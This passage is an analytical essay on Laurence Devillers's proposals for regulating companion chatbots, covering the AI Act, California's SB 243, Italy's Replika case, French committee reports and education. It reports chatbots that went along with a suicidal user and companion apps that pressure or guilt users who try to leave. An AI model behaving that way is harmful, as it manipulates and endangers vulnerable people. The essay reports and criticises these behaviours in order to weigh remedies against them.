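Devillers seems not to have commented publicly on this death, or on Replika by name, although she gives many interviews and may have done so in one of them. Her remark to DirectIndustry is about children, so it fits the later American cases better. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life in April 2025, following months of conversations with ChatGPT. DW's *OpenAI under fire* (2025) reports that they believe ChatGPT contributed significantly to his death. LCP's *IA, une amie qui vous veut du bien ?* (2026), a French television debate from December 2026, mentions the suit but no ruling. Other families sued Character.AI over harm to minors. The company told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in July 2026 that it had settled all of those claims (*Misaligned*, 2026), so no court is likely to decide what part its chatbots played.

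The Belgian logs do show that a system failed to protect a man in danger, whatever he would have done without it. He told a chatbot that he wanted to die, and it went along with him. The company added its warning message soon after his death became public, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

It is unclear whether he would have lived without the chatbot. He had been unwell for two years. About a year before his death, before he discovered Eliza, he went to an emergency department at his wife's urging, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. His widow and his own psychiatrist knew him and may well be right about the cause, but neither could see how those six weeks would have gone without Eliza. He might have recovered, or found the same encouragement on a forum.

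We also can't judge from one death how common such harm is. LCP cites OpenAI's figure that more than a million users a week raise suicidal thoughts or intentions with its chatbot. Among so many people in distress, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does, and some of them will leave long conversations behind. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the risk, researchers would have to compare these users with equally distressed people who don't use one.

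The same caution applies to reports of benefit. In the student survey, about 3 per cent of the Replika users said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Like the widow, they can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, and it would be odd to accept their accounts and dismiss hers.

Devillers's statement that children had taken their lives "using these systems" is literally true. It is enough to support her argument for stricter laws on chatbots, because a product that encourages a suicidal teenager is dangerous even if that teenager would have died anyway. If she meant that chatbots are causing enough suicides among children to show up in the statistics, nobody has shown that yet.

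## What remedies does she propose, and how far have they been adopted?

Devillers wants stricter laws for chatbots, industrial standards that products can be certified against, and ethics teaching that starts with young children. Since 2025, lawmakers have made some progress on stricter laws, mainly to protect minors, but standards and teaching have advanced much less.

In the November 2025 interview with DirectIndustry, she called law, standards and ethics the "three major pillars". She had earlier put less weight on law. In Sorbonne University's portrait, which is undated but lists none of her books after 2020, she says "I'm not looking to regulate" and that she wants to lay the groundwork for good practice instead. She also asks for safeguards so that the people who build these systems "don't go too far", so her later position isn't a reversal. But good practice depends on companies choosing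 to follow it, and by 2025 she was arguing that Europe's rules were too weak.

### Is the AI Act as weak as she says?

Devillers told DirectIndustry that "we were misled" over the AI Act. The Act put chatbots in what she called the "moderate risk" category, and to counter the danger "we simply said we should avoid subliminal manipulation".

Devillers is broadly right about how the EU AI Act classifies companion apps. The Act sets duties according to what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, so its maker has to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A companion app that someone confides in every night usually has much lighter duties, chiefly to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

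She is wrong that the Act bars only subliminal manipulation. Article 5 also bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Her description better fits the European Commission's 2021 draft, whose ban on manipulative techniques covered only subliminal ones.

Even so, her complaint that the text is "not precise enough" has some merit. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In the farewell experiment, a companion app that answered a goodbye by hinting that it had more to say kept people for about a minute and a half, which is hardly significant harm. Any real harm would come from hundreds of such conversations, and a regulator would have to show that the replies caused it. The company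 could also argue that the technique wasn't purposeful because the model had learned it from its training data.

Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities either. The Act protects an isolated 85-year-old woman because of her age, but it's unclear whether it protects a lonely 40-year-old man. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that legislators did not write Article 5 with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

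The Act's limits on emotion recognition concern Devillers's own field, but they cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. They would not protect Claire, the invented user who typed to her companion app that she was worn out, though they might if she accepted the app's offer of paid voice calls. This distinction is strange, because what people type to a companion often reveals more than their tone of voice.

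The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, left these bans in place but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For sensitive uses, including biometrics, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* by CeSIA, a French non-profit concerned with AI risk. The table shows how the main rules stand in December 2026.

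| Rule in the AI Act | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability | Age, disability, or social or economic situation, with a similar test of harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Exceptions for medical and safety reasons | Applies since February 2025 |
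| Duty of disclosure | Telling people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious | Applies since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for other emotion recognition | Systems that read emotions from biometric data | Postponed to December 2027 |

A separate proposal, which the Commission presented on 17 September 2026, comes closest to what Devillers wants. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, it aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Roeingh explains that companion apps open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and that the duty would also cover general-purpose chatbots. This scope fits Devillers's argument because she rarely distinguishes companion chatbots from those used as tools.

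Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* adds that chatbots would have to establish users' ages. It quotes the commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. But the KIDS Act is still a proposal, and it would do nothing for the older people and lonely adults Devillers also worries about.

### California's law

Devillers held up California as an example for Europe. She told DirectIndustry that a law passed there on 13 October would take effect on 1 July 2026. By her account, it required companion chatbots to prevent emotional dependence, handle and encode emotional data in a particular way, and avoid "loneliness bias".

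The law is SB 243. She gives the correct signing date, but the law took effect on 1 January 2026. She may have been thinking of 1 July 2027, when operators must start sending annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Her account of what SB 243 contains is less accurate. As signed, the law has no general duty to prevent emotional dependence and no special rules for emotional data, and it doesn't mention loneliness bias. It requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

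Users whom the operator knows to be minors get more protection. By default, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by a violation can sue.

An early version of the bill came closer to Devillers's description. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. So the law she praised deals mostly with suicide and disclosure, and omits much of what she wanted Europe to copy. The duty concerning suicidal users is still an advance, because a working protocol should have changed how the Belgian man's chatbot answered him.

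### Italy's action against Replika

Italy acted against a companion app before either law existed. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika. The app asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, but had no way to check their age. The Garante said the app put minors and emotionally fragile people at particular risk.

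The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, so it had to prove only that Luka was handling personal data unlawfully, not that Replika had made anyone dependent. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using the data. It also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient.

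This is partly encouraging for Devillers's case, since a regulator can use an ordinary law to act quickly against a companion app. But a company could satisfy a privacy regulator with a clear legal basis, a better privacy notice and a working age check, and still send adults guilt-inducing replies whenever they try to leave.

### What French committees recommended

Devillers helped write the French document closest to her proposals, the CNPEN's opinion no. 3 on conversational agents, which the committee adopted in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. COMETS's *The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots* (2024) summarises recommendations from this and related opinions. The recommendations are that designers should limit how far they personify a chatbot and tell users that they are talking to a machine, and that public authorities should regulate chatbots in children's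 toys, "deadbots" that imitate someone who has died, and "guardian angel" chatbots.

COMETS also attributes a more specific rule to Devillers's book on emotional robots. If a manufacturer programs a robot to influence people's behaviour, for instance to help them drink less or stop smoking, it should tell them so, obtain their consent and let them withdraw it at any time. This is her most useful proposal on nudging, because it separates help that people have asked for, such as a chatbot nagging them about cigarettes, from pressure they don't know about. The participants in the farewell experiment, for example, had not agreed to be made curious as they were leaving.

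Consent is a weak safeguard because people usually click through an app's terms on the first day, before they have formed any attachment, and may no longer want to withdraw by the time it matters. A company would have to ask for consent again later for the rule to do much good.

Devillers was neither in the COMETS working group nor among the people it consulted, although Serge Tisseron was. The committee endorsed the earlier recommendations to companies and added its own for researchers. It wrote that some public research strengthens users' attachment to machines without enough thought about the purposes and effects, and it asked researchers to weigh the drawbacks of giving robots a human form or the ability to detect and simulate emotions. That criticism applies to affective computing as a whole, including the kind of work Devillers built her career on.

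The most recent of these documents is a report that a nine-member commission on generative AI delivered to President Macron on 10 November 2026. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* ("protecting without preventing") lists the members, and Devillers is not among them. One of the three co-chairs, the computer scientist Serena Villata, had served on the CNPEN, according to CNRS, so some continuity with the earlier work is likely, but this doesn't show that the commission took its ideas from Devillers.

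The report's diagnosis still matches hers. It links emotional dependence to flattery and excessive humanlike design, especially in companion apps. One chapter heading in the version from CIANum, the council that set up the commission, describes the present legal framework as partial and ill-suited to the vulnerabilities that generative AI creates.

Several of the commission's 18 recommendations go further than what Devillers asked for in the DirectIndustry interview. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports that the commission wants strict limits on flattery and humanlike behaviour from the design stage, to stop companies exploiting users' psychological weaknesses for profit. According to Lui Magazine's *Édito IA : la flatterie des chatbots, un modèle d'affaires* (2026), overly human features would be off by default, and users could see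 what a system had inferred about them. The recommendations have no legal force yet, and some depend on agreement with other European countries.

### Standards and tests

Industrial standards set out in technical detail how a company can show that its product complies with the law. Devillers, who has worked with France's standards body AFNOR, told DirectIndustry that she sees few companies taking much interest in these standards, although companies need them to sell certifiable products.

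The AI Act may be part of the reason. Regulators presume that a company following an official European standard meets the matching duties under the Act, but most of those duties concern high-risk systems. Companion app makers have few duties to meet, so a certificate is worth little to them. Devillers's call for standards therefore depends on her call for stricter law, which would give these makers more duties and so a reason to want the standards.

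She also objects that developers test chatbots mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and seldom in real interaction. Her objection seems right for attachment in particular, because a model could answer perfectly when asked whether guilt-tripping is wrong and still guilt-trip a user who says goodbye. The audit of companion apps found such replies by simulating whole conversations.

The 2026 commission has taken up much the same idea. Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026) reports that the commission wants independent evaluations before and after a system goes on the market. It also wants authorities and approved researchers to have access to data on how companies train models and make money from them, and on how people use them. The evaluations after release are probably more important here, because dependence may take months to develop,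 whereas a test before release can catch a clingy goodbye in an afternoon. COMETS had already recommended large, long-term studies in realistic conditions, with an observatory to collect the data.

Devillers had once suggested an ethics index to help companies and users choose between tools, a DirectIndustry interviewer recalled, and she confirmed that it hadn't happened. A crude version would not be hard to start, since buyers could already use the results of the companion-app audit to rank the apps.

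The interviewer also recalled Devillers's call for a "COP for robotics", named after the UN's climate conferences, and asked whether the growing number of AI summits was a step in that direction. She said yes. That is a generous reading, because the AI summits have no treaty like the one under which governments negotiate at a climate COP.

### Lessons about attachment

Devillers has worked on the third pillar, education, herself. The Blaise Pascal Foundation, which she chairs, has made short teaching modules that explain harassment, what it means to capture someone's attention or attachment, and what happens when "the computer does my homework". She told DirectIndustry that the foundation was struggling to get France's education ministry to adopt them. She described a "cosmic void" in education and wanted proper teacher training instead of online courses and a superficial "sprinkling".

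The 2026 commission agrees at least on the aim. According to Xinhua, it recommends teaching people about AI on a large scale from an early age. Neither that recommendation nor the foundation's modules amount to a national curriculum, and Devillers offered no evidence that the modules change how children behave. A school could test this fairly easily by giving the lesson to a randomly chosen half of its classes and seeing whether those pupils are quicker than the others to leave a chatbot that begs them to stay.

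### Objections

Dependence is hard to define in law. The review Dolan reports describes involvement with chatbots as a wide spectrum, and legislators have to draw a line somewhere along it. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for harm that emerges only over time. Under the KIDS Act, providers would still have to judge which features are likely to create dependence.

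The best answer to this objection is to regulate what companies do instead of what users feel. A law could ban chatbot replies that put emotional pressure on someone who is leaving, and an inspector could check for them without deciding whether any user was dependent. The commission's proposal to switch off overly human features works this way. So does Devillers's rule about consent to influence, although she doesn't seem to have offered it as an answer to the objection. In the interview, she asked for more precision but didn't say how a law should define dependence.

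Strict rules may also take away support that people value. China now forbids companion chatbots to induce emotional dependence or addiction. *Les utilisateurs chinois de bots compagnons IA ont fait des adieux déchirants*, an article on the French site Developpez, describes users' heart-rending farewells to their virtual partners after the rules came in. In 2023, many Replika users said they were grieving after its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play, which it later restored for existing users. Such grief supports Devillers's warning about attachment, but acting on the warning can also cause it.

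"I'm very pro-technology, but I'm completely against putting this in everyone's hands", Devillers told DirectIndustry, adding that the makers let people believe things that are false. Her position leaves room for the medical uses she supports, but a rule that kept companions for medical use would exclude the many lonely people who are not patients.

In its summary, the CNRS says the 2026 report argues for removing all "biais affectif" (emotional bias) from these systems. Taken literally, that would rule out some of the machines Devillers hopes will help depressed people. Switching humanlike features off by default seems a better compromise, though she doesn't suggest it, since adults who want them could turn them back on. A company that has to close a companion down could at least give users a few months' notice, which isn't her suggestion either.

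A further objection is that education makes users responsible for protecting themselves from products that companies have designed to keep them engaged. The commission says that this burden should not fall on users or the people around them. Ursula von der Leyen likewise said, when she presented the KIDS Act, that parents cannot compete with algorithms and shouldn't have to. Knowledge also may not protect people much. COMETS notes that users tend to form a bond even when they know they are talking to a machine. This is also a reason not to expect much from the AI Act's duty of disclosure.

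Devillers's proposals contain a reply to this objection, though she hasn't put it in these terms. She lists education alongside law and standards, and she wants engineers as well as users to learn ethics. The objection would be much stronger if she proposed only lessons. Lessons also have an advantage over the age limits in the KIDS Act, because they reach children who get round the age check.
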